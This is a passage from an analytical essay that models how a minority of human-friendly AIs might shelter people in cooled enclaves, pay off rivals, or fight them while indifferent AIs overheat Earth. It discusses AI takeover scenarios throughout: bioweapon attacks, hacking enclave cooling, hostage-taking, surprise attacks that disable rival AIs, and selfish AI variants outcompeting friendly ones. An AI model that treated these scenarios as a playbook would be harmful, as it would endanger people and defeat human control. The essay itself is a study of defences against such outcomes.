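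Neither experiment shows that an enclave could repair itself. An energy centre outside the seal supplied Biosphere 2's electricity and the hot and cold water that controlled its temperature. The crew didn't make their own pumps, glass, medicines or computer chips. A lasting enclave needs factories for all of these, so the friendly AIs have to keep some industry of their own inside the wall or within reach of it.

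### Cooling

On an overheated planet, an enclave needs machines to push its heat out into hotter air. If the inside is at a temperature T꜀ and the outside at Tₕ, both in kelvin, the most heat that an ideal machine can move per unit of work is

T꜀/(Tₕ − T꜀).

The table shows what it would take to hold the inside at 295 K (22 °C). The last column assumes that real machines work half as well as ideal ones.

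| Outside temperature | Heat moved per unit of work, ideal machine | Extra electricity for cooling, real machine |
|---|---|---|
| 310 K (37 °C) | 19.7 | 10% |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 8.4 | 24% |
| 353 K (80 °C) | 5.1 | 39% |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 3.8 | 53% |

Cooling therefore adds only modestly to the energy an enclave needs, even at an average temperature of 330 K, where a moist greenhouse begins. If heat made the outdoors deadly everywhere, an enclave could cope mostly by building more power stations.

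It does change how people should farm. At an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, a glass farm like Biosphere 2's would let in 20 to 25 kilowatts of heat per person. Pumping that heat out would take about 5 kilowatts when it is 330 K outside, nearly as much as the lamps use at 2% efficiency. At 373 K it would take more than 10 kilowatts, so growing food under lamps behind a thick, insulated wall would use less electricity than growing it in sunlight.

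Pressure sets a harder limit than temperature. At 373 K, steam above the oceans could press on an enclave's walls as hard as the whole atmosphere does now. If the oceans boiled away completely, cities on the surface could not survive the pressure, which would rise to around 270 times today's, similar to that nearly 3 kilometres under the sea.

### Power for a million people and for eight billion

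People worldwide now use an average of about 2.4 kilowatts each, including industry and transport. Suppose people in an enclave use the same amount, plus the power needed to grow their food, and the outside temperature is 330 K.

| How people get their food | Power per person, with cooling | A million people | Eight billion people | Multiple of today's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps, 1% efficient | 17 kW | 17 GW | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ W | 7 |
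| Lamps, 2% efficient | 10 kW | 10 GW | 8 × 10¹³ W | 4 |
| Bacteria or much better lamps, 10% efficient | 4.4 kW | 4.4 GW | 3.5 × 10¹³ W | 1.8 |

A million people would thus need about as much power as ten large power stations produce. Everybody alive would need a few times what the world uses today. Supplying that much is impossible now, but it is less than 1% of the 10¹⁶ watts at which waste heat would warm Earth by 6 K, so the enclaves' own heat would hardly matter.

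Construction might be a bigger obstacle than power. Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated in 2020 that everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes, or about 140 tonnes per person, and that people were adding 30 billion tonnes a year. If enclaves needed as much material per person, housing everybody would take 37 years at that rate. An economy 16 times as large could do it in a little over two years if it built nothing else. The friendly AIs own only part of the economy, so they would have to start early or leave people out. They could avoid much of the work by sealing and cooling existing cities.

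### Where to build

Most studies of refuges consider small shelters for surviving a disaster and rebuilding afterwards. Beckstead doubts that they would help much in a case like this in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). He counts runaway AI as "overkill", because an enemy that powerful could easily destroy any survivors, and he thinks refuges do little against very long-lasting damage to the environment. Switzerland's communal bunkers, for example, have room for the whole population but food for only four and a half months.

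These objections are weaker when friendly AIs maintain and defend the refuge. People wouldn't have to wait for the outside world to recover, because the enclave would be their permanent home. But Beckstead's point about a powerful enemy still holds if the defenders are much weaker than the attackers.

In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) propose "surface-independence", meaning complete isolation from Earth's surface, as the gold standard. A refuge could achieve it underground, underwater or in space. Underground, rock keeps out storms and some weapons, and surface heat would reach only about 100 metres down in a century. The refuge's own heat is the harder problem. A person using 8 kilowatts would warm about 12,000 cubic metres of rock by 10 K every year, and a million people would warm 12 cubic kilometres by the same amount. Baum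 and colleagues suggest sending the heat through networks of pipes or into running groundwater, or building inside ice, though ice would be a poor choice on a warming planet. An underground city would almost certainly need a link to the surface to get rid of its heat, and attackers could find and cut that link.

The sea carries heat away better than rock does. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) notes that the oceans average about 6 °C, whereas rock gets some 25 °C hotter with every kilometre of depth. Even if 10¹⁷ watts of heat went entirely into the oceans, warming them by one degree would take nearly two years. Turchin and Green suggest turning an old nuclear submarine into a refuge for 100 to 300 people, at a cost of up to a billion dollars. A fleet of about ten purpose-built submarines could hold 2,000 to 5,000 people for around $100 billion.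 At a cost of at least $20 million per person, submarines could preserve humanity but not most of the people now alive.

Refuges on islands and mountains need fewer resources, but they help only while the open air is still bearable. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green suggest that people might survive an average global temperature of about 330 K (57 °C) on the Himalayan plateau, between 4,000 and 6,000 metres. This looks too hopeful, because very humid air at that temperature cools by less than 3 K per kilometre of height. The plateau would probably still be above 40 °C and too humid for sweating to help.

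Space has the opposite advantages. A habitat there gets constant sunlight and needs no refrigeration, because a two-sided radiator of about 10 square metres at room temperature gives off 8 kilowatts. But people need protection from cosmic rays. In 1975, a NASA study group designed a ring-shaped station for 10,000 people with a mass of about 10 million tonnes, nearly all of it shielding. At 1,000 tonnes per person, housing eight billion people would take slightly more material than Eros, an asteroid about 34 kilometres long, contains. Getting them all into space would take 80 million launches of 100 passengers each. Baum and colleagues suggest adding refuges to missions that go to space for other reasons, which would be easy in an economy that already mined the Moon and asteroids.

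For most people, then, the realistic choice is a sealed city on or just below the surface, with its power stations and cooling plants nearby. Submarines, deep shelters and space stations could serve as backup refuges for a few thousand people.

### Could a weaker AI protect people in time?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responds to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which one AI covers the prairies with factories and then kills nearly everybody with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the attacker gains enormous powers while everybody else's abilities stay the same. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can by then fit people's buildings with sensors, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps.

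He estimates that cleaner air would cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut the spread 18-fold, enough to stop measles. He admits that an all-out biological war would still be extremely dangerous, and that his arguments don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones.

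The argument about speed also applies well to planet-wide damage. World industry would need to double only twice to power enclaves for everybody, whereas waste heat becomes dangerous after about nine doublings. Even a minority of human-friendly AIs would therefore have some years to build the enclaves, if it started before people noticed the heat.

The protection itself carries over less well. Filters in 90% of buildings may end an epidemic, because the germ runs out of people to infect, but cooling in 90% of buildings protects only the people inside them. Filters also do nothing for a field that has become too hot for crops. And Buterin counts on deterrence, since an AI might not attack if its attack were likely to fail even partly, but that wouldn't stop an AI that pollutes without attacking anyone.

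Buterin sets three conditions for such defences to work. Local forces that aren't puppets of the strongest AI must control physical security. That AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. All three matter for enclaves, but the condition about hacking may matter most, because people in a city at 57 °C would depend on cooling software to survive. Buterin expects AI to find nearly all the flaws in critical software before anyone uses it, though he concedes that many security experts aren't so optimistic. The third condition could fail even without AI manipulation, if people refused to move indoors while the weather was still pleasant.

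### Who would break in?

An indifferent AI would find little worth taking in an enclave. At 10,000 people per square kilometre, enclaves for eight billion would occupy 0.16% of Earth's surface. Their steel and concrete would be no better than what the AI could make elsewhere without a fight. Turchin and Green likewise think that even a hostile AI might not bother to hunt down small groups on remote islands that posed no threat, though they warn this could change over time. An AI that wanted all of Earth would be an exception.

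An AI might still fear that people inside an enclave would build a rival AI. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing people sounds easier than monitoring them all. Enclaves make monitoring easier, though, because everything that enters passes through a few entrances and a large computing project would noticeably raise power use. The friendly AIs could let outsiders inspect the entrances and the power supply.

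The greater danger is an AI that wants something from the friendly AIs. An enclave puts a million potential hostages in one place, and an attacker doesn't have to breach the wall if it can destroy the cooling plant. Stored ice would keep the enclave cool for a while. If the residents shut down the farm lamps and everything else they could spare, cutting the heat to 1 kilowatt per person, 200 kilograms of ice would absorb one person's heat for a day. A three-month reserve would take 18 tonnes per person. But the ice wouldn't protect the enclave from missiles, and a city that gives off ten gigawatts of heat can't conceal its location.

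The friendly AIs could build many enclaves, so that no single attack would kill everyone. Suppose there were 20, each with a 10% chance of lasting a century. If their fates were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one survived, but on average only a tenth of the people would be in the surviving enclaves. The chance that at least one survived would be much lower if the enclaves shared a design flaw or if a single hack could disable all their cooling systems. Keeping humanity going is close to a best-shot problem, in which one success is enough, whereas keeping everybody alive requires every enclave to survive. Small hidden refuges would help humanity continue, but only strong defences around the large cities would help keep everybody alive.

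### People kept as data

If the friendly AIs couldn't hold even an enclave, they could still store information about people. A genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the genomes of everyone alive would fit on about 200,000 of today's 30-terabyte hard drives. Somebody with artificial wombs might later use the genomes to raise new people, which would continue the species but wouldn't save anyone now living.

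Saving individuals would mean recording their brains. Detailed images of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger. A bare list of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, at ten bytes each, would take only about one petabyte, or 33 such drives per person. Nobody knows whether that list would be enough to bring the person back. But drives use no power in storage, and friendly AIs could hide copies all over the solar system. This helps explain why Greenblatt ranks this option as far less demanding than the others.

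People disagree about whether being preserved as a stored brain scan counts as survival. Buterin criticises a scenario in which robots scan the victims' brains and store copies for study or possible revival, and he still describes this as the part where everyone dies. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would object to it, but not if they agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. Soares considers restoration by somebody else a possible afterlife, but he still calls what comes before it death.

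The argument for counting a scanned copy as survival is that a person's memories, character and plans matter more than the cells that carry them, and the body replaces most of its molecules over a lifetime anyway. Critics usually reply by imagining a scan that does no harm. Someone who left the scanner healthy and then learned they were about to die would probably take little comfort in the stored copy.

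## What share of total power would each defence need?

The strategy-stealing assumption, which suggests that friendly AIs could keep their share of power by copying their rivals, takes its name from an argument about board games. In a symmetrical game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy. In Christiano's 2019 version, whatever an AI with inhuman aims could do to gain influence over the future, a group of people with similar resources could do something comparable and gain about as much.

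Part of the argument is a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which covers games where players divide a fixed total under rules that treat everybody alike. Suppose one team has nine-tenths of the players. It can split into nine groups, each as large as the other team, and have each group choose its moves the way the other team does. All ten groups then expect the same winnings, so the large team can expect at least nine-tenths of the total. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of a hedge fund that accidentally hands a tenth of its money to a competitor. If the fund splits the rest into nine funds that all copy the competitor, it should keep about nine-tenths of the wealth.

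But the theorem guarantees nothing for the small team, which here is the friendly AIs. In one of Taylor's games, each player picks an option, and those who picked the most popular one share the whole prize. With 100 options, a majority can secretly agree on one at random, so each outsider has a 1% chance of guessing it. A team with 49% of the players would then expect at most 1% of the prize.

Other rules favour the small team. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour share $5. Two players team up and pick different colours. The other three, also playing as a team, do best by splitting two and one. Each team then has one winner, so the team with three-fifths of the players gets only half the money.

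In practice, the share a minority keeps probably depends on whether the majority acts together. If eight indifferent AIs each hold 10% of the world's resources and don't cooperate, a friendly bloc with 20% is the strongest power and could well keep that share.

But a fifth of the universe doesn't include a livable Earth, because AIs can divide galaxies between them but not the air. If friendly AIs copied the others by building factories to gain influence, their own heat would make the overheating worse. Christiano also thinks that a majority can stop a minority from using a strategy the majority can't copy, but that a minority can't do this to a majority. A friendly majority could ban overheating the planet and overpower anyone who tried it, but a friendly minority would have to repair the damage, buy off the majority, defeat it, or shelter people from the effects.

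### Cleaning up and paying

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a world in which a tenth of all superintelligent AIs share human values. They think people would be safer there than under a single AI with a one-in-ten chance of sharing those values. They also think humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs is on its side, but they don't say how large that mass would need to be.

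Some simple arithmetic gives a first idea. The models that follow are illustrations rather than published results, and they are only as good as the numbers that go into them. Of their share *s*, the friendly AIs spend a fraction *v*, the protection budget, on protecting people. Suppose a defence takes A units of their resources for every unit that the others own. Then they need *vs* to be at least A(1 − *s*), so the smallest share that works is

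s = A/(v + A).

For clean-up, let *p* be the part of the others' resources that goes into the polluting activity, and *k* the clean-up ratio. Then A = *kp* and

s = kp/(v + kp).

If cleaning up takes as many resources as polluting (*k* = 1), the others spend a tenth of their resources on energy (*p* = 0.1), and the friendly AIs devote half of theirs to cleanup (*v* = 0.5), the friendly AIs need 17% of total power. With the earlier range of *k* for carbon dioxide from coal (0.5 to 3.3), they need between 9% and 40%. A shade against waste heat has a *k* below 0.001, so they need at most about 0.02%. Once there is no more sunlight to block, *k* is infinite and no share is enough.

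The formula assumes that the friendly AIs' own industry is clean. It also ignores the damage that Earth can absorb without help, which matters less each time the economy doubles. The share of total power needed depends heavily on how much the friendly AIs care. If they spend 1% of their resources on clean-up instead of 50%, it rises from 17% to 91%.

For payment, A is the cost of restraint, *c*, so

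s = c/(v + c).

If all the other AIs wait together and each accepts a billionth of what it owns in return, the friendly AIs need only two billionths of the world's resources. But each AI might ask for what it would lose by waiting alone. In an economy that doubles every year, an AI that waits one month loses 5.6% of what it owns, and the friendly AIs would then need 10% of the world's resources.

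Even that is enough for only one month. The friendly AIs would have used half of what they owned, leaving them with about 5% of the world's resources. A second month at the same rate would take 5.3%, which is more than they would have left.

If the other AIs demand ten times their loss, the share of total power the friendly AIs need rises from 10% to 53%. If their loss is a billionth, they could demand a thousand times as much and the friendly AIs would still need only two millionths. Excessive demands are therefore a serious problem only when restraint already means a large loss.

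### Fighting

Economists model fights with contest functions, which convert what each side spends into its chance of winning. In the version that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls the ratio form, a side that spends C₁ against C₂ has odds of winning of (C₁/C₂)^m. The number *m* measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. If both sides commit the same fraction of what they own, the friendly AIs' odds are

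(s/(1 − s))^m.

| Friendly share | Chance of winning, *m* = 0.7 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 27% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 43% | 40% | 23% |
| Share needed for a 90% chance | 96% | 90% | 68% |

No value of *m* gives a minority better than even odds. When *m* is low, luck plays a large part, which helps the weaker side but leaves even a strong majority unsure of winning. In the combat equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, the stronger army always wins. Hirshleifer treats these equations as the case of infinite *m*.

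Estimates of *m* from real battles cover most of this range. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated it at 0.70 from 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and at 3.42 from 188 records of fighting in the Second World War. If modern war is more like the Second World War, a friendly minority with a fifth of the world's power has about a 1% chance of winning an all-out war. But Hwang measured strength by numbers of soldiers for the older battles and by a ratio of estimated combat power for the newer ones, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. They also may not apply to a whole war, which contains many battles. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, found very little research that estimates such functions from data on warfare.

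Growth could also change the odds. In Hirshleifer's other version, the difference form, success depends on how many more units one side commits than the other. He thinks it suits fights in which the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired, because a side that commits nothing can still keep something. With the formula's parameter *k* (unrelated to the clean-up ratio) set at 0.04, as in his examples, a side that commits 20 units against 80 has an 8% chance. If both sides double their units, its chance drops to 0.8%, although its share is the same. In the ratio form, its chance would stay the same. Hwang tested a function that includes both forms as special cases. The results for seventeenth-century battles were close to the ratio form, but those for the Second World War were inconclusive.

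The table also assumes that both sides care equally about winning, but an indifferent AI has little use for a livable Earth or a ruined one. Hirshleifer works through a difference-form contest in which one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 and the second gives up, so the first gets 93% of the prize. If the others commit only a fraction *w* of their resources, the share that gives the friendly AIs a 90% chance is

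s = 9^(1/m) w/(v + 9^(1/m) w).

With *v* at one half and *w* at 1%, the friendly AIs need 15% of total power if *m* is 1, but only 4% if *m* is 3. More decisive war now helps them because they put more power into it than their opponents do.

The stakes could plausibly be small in a dispute over one factory site or one sunshade. That is much less plausible if the friendly AIs try to destroy most of the world's industry, because its owners would then be fighting for nearly everything they have.

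Making a threat takes less power than winning a conflict. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between people and an AI that no longer needs their labour and doesn't care about them. The two sides can agree on terms that leave people better off than before AI only if the fraction of the AI's possible output that people can destroy is larger than the share of resources they need to be as well off as before. In Mohseni's formula, if AI makes resources 100 times as productive in human hands, people need 1% of them to be as well off as before, so they must be able to destroy more than 1% of the AI's possible output.

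A friendly minority could supply that ability. If each unit it spends on weapons can destroy *e* units of the others' property, A becomes *c*/*e*. With *c* at 5.6%, *e* at 3 and *v* at one half, the minority needs 3.6% of total power, compared with 10% for paying. This estimate leaves out retaliation, which would harm people more than machines. Mohseni also expects the leverage to shrink as AIs become more capable, because the same amount of damage would be a smaller fraction of what they can produce.

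### Sheltering

An enclave needs roughly the same power and materials however large the rest of the economy gets. Guarding it is different, because potential attackers grow with the economy. Let E be what the enclaves use, in multiples of today's world energy use, and let N be the size of the economy compared with today's. Suppose the others spend a fraction *a* of their resources on attacks, and attackers have to spend *r* times as much as the guards to match them. If energy use stands in for resources in general, the friendly AIs need

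s = (E/N + a/r)/(v + a/r).

Enclaves for all eight billion people would use about four times today's energy if they grow food under lamps at 2% efficiency. With *v* at one half and no attacks, the friendly AIs would need half of all resources after the economy doubles four times, 12.5% after six doublings, and 1.6% after nine, when waste heat becomes dangerous. For enclaves of a million people, they would need 0.1% before any growth.

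Attacks set a minimum for these shares. If the others spend a tenth of their resources on breaking in and *r* is 3, the friendly AIs need 18% of total power after six doublings, 8% after nine, and at least about 6% however many doublings there are. If the others spend everything they have, the minimum is 40%.

These figures give the guards only an even chance against the attackers. Jia and Skaperdas describe a contest function that includes a defender's advantage by multiplying the defender's strength by a constant. With such a function and an *m* of 3, a 90% chance of holding out takes about twice as many guards, which raises the share needed after nine doublings from 8% to between 13% and 14%.

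### Which numbers matter most?

The table gives the required shares for two protection budgets. Its figures for enclaves assume that the economy has doubled nine times and that *r* is 3.

| Defence and assumptions | Friendly AIs spend 10% | Friendly AIs spend 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Removing carbon dioxide, *k* = 0.5 | 33% | 9% |
| Removing carbon dioxide, *k* = 3.3 | 77% | 40% |
| Shade, *k* = 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
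| Shade at a hundred times that cost | 9% | 2% |
| Payment, *c* = one billionth | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Payment, *c* = 5.6% | 36% | 10% |
| Payment, *c* = 50% | 83% | 50% |
| 90% chance of winning a war, *m* = 1, equal effort | 90% | 90% |
| 90% chance of winning a war, *m* = 3, equal effort | 68% | 68% |
| 90% chance of winning, *m* = 3, others commit 1% | 17% | 4% |
| Enclaves for everybody, no attack | 8% | 1.6% |
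| Enclaves, others spend a tenth on attacks | 31% | 8% |
| Enclaves, others spend everything on attacks | 79% | 41% |

How much is given up through restraint matters most by far, because it can move the required share from practically zero to more than half. Better carbon filters can't change the share that much. How hard the others fight matters second most, for both wars and enclaves. The fraction of their resources that friendly AIs devote to protection also matters a good deal, because those that devote a tenth are in danger in many cases where those that devote half are safe.

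### Losing ground

All these shares apply to a single moment, and a friendly minority that spends half its income on people won't keep its share for long. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares two investors who start with $50 each. One doubles their money every year and the other triples theirs. After ten years, the slower investor has less than 2% of their combined wealth.

Suppose growth depends on reinvestment, and the indifferent AIs reinvest everything. Each time they double, friendly AIs that spend a fraction *v* on protection grow only by a factor of 2^(1 − v). The ratio of what the friendly AIs own to what the others own, *s*/(1 − *s*), therefore changes by a factor of

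2^(−v) per doubling.

If *v* is 50%, ten doublings cut this ratio by a factor of 32, so friendly AIs that started with 25% of all resources would end up with 1%. They would end up with 14% if *v* were 10%, and nearly 24% if *v* were 1%.

A long clean-up would therefore require a starting share much larger than 17%. The friendly AIs would have to start with 86% to still have 17% after spending half their income for ten doublings, so no minority could do it.

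The friendly AIs could reinvest everything at first and spend heavily only at the end. If they spent nothing for eight doublings and half of their income for the last two, their share of total power would fall from 25% to 14% instead of 1%. That could work for a sunshade, which nobody needs until industry is enormous. It works less well for enclaves, which take years to build, and worst for a treaty, because restraint means giving up more once the factories are running.

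The friendly AIs can start with a smaller share if a limit binds everyone early. Suppose they spend half their income on clean-up for two doublings, and then a treaty stops pollution from growing while industry continues to grow in space. To have 17% when the treaty begins, they have to start with 29%, not 86%. Under the treaty, the clean-up stays the same size while their income grows, so it takes a smaller part of it every year. In this model, the remaining clean-up reduces the ratio of their resources to the others' by at most another half, however long it lasts.

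An early limit also takes less force to defend. Suppose the friendly AIs have 20 units of industry, and a hold-out with 1 unit starts to double every year while the treaty keeps everyone else on Earth at the same size. If *m* is 1, the friendly AIs alone have a 95% chance of beating the hold-out in the first year. Five years later, it has 32 units and their chance is 38%. If *m* is 3, their chance falls from nearly 100% to 20% over the same five years.

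Competition may also make friendly AIs less friendly over time. In Mohseni's model, variants of an AI that keep more for themselves displace variants that give more to people. Care for people lasts only if selfish variants are reliably penalized, for example when customers leave or a developer retires the system. The friendly AIs would have to police their own copies and successors as well as their rivals. A rule that took the same fraction of income from every AI would remove the friendly AIs' disadvantage, but a minority can't impose one by itself.

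### What a single share leaves out

Friendly AIs might hold different shares of different kinds of power, such as 30% of the world's factories but only 5% of its weapons. The factories would give them considerable leverage in a treaty negotiation, but with an *m* of 3, their weapons would give them about a one in 7,000 chance of winning a war. A sunshade would depend on having rockets and aircraft and being able to protect them. Each formula should therefore use the friendly AIs' share of whatever that defence depends on. A minority that could choose its investments would do better to dominate one essential industry than to own a fifth of everything.

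Surprise can also beat size. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AIs, one of which starts later than the other. The leader disables its rival if its attack is ready before the rival's defence, which happens when

attack time < lag + defence time.

For example, if an attack takes 30 days to prepare, and the rival starts 20 days late and needs 15 days to build a defence, the defence is ready five days too late and the rival loses. In this model, resources matter only if they make an AI faster. The model allows a single attack that either works completely or fails, so it fits the first weeks of a race better than a world in which many AIs have guarded against each other for years. Even in that world, somebody could invent a weapon that no one has prepared for.

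Evidence from human wars points the same way, though less dramatically. According to Jia and Skaperdas, a study by Rotte and Schmidt found that surprise raised an attacker's chance of winning a battle by 14 percentage points and better leadership raised it by 45. Increasing the attacker's numerical advantage from, say, 2:1 to 3:1 added only about 5 points. However, the historians who rated the leadership knew who had won, so they may have overrated the winners.

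The formulas also treat everybody else as one block. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) points out that two-player models leave out alliances, shared information and gifts of resources between players. All of these could help a minority, particularly if the indifferent AIs distrust each other more than they distrust the friendly ones.

Averages can also hide a dangerous hold-out. Suppose the friendly AIs own 10% of everything. The others are patient, except for one AI with 5% that wants to cover Earth in factories and would lose everything it cares about by holding back. The average cost of restraint among the others is then about 5.6%, as in the payment example, and buying them all off would again take half of what the friendly AIs own. The friendly AIs could instead pay the patient ones almost nothing and use force against the one that refuses. With twice its resources and an *m* of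 3, they would have an 89% chance of winning, as long as the patient AIs stayed out of the fight.
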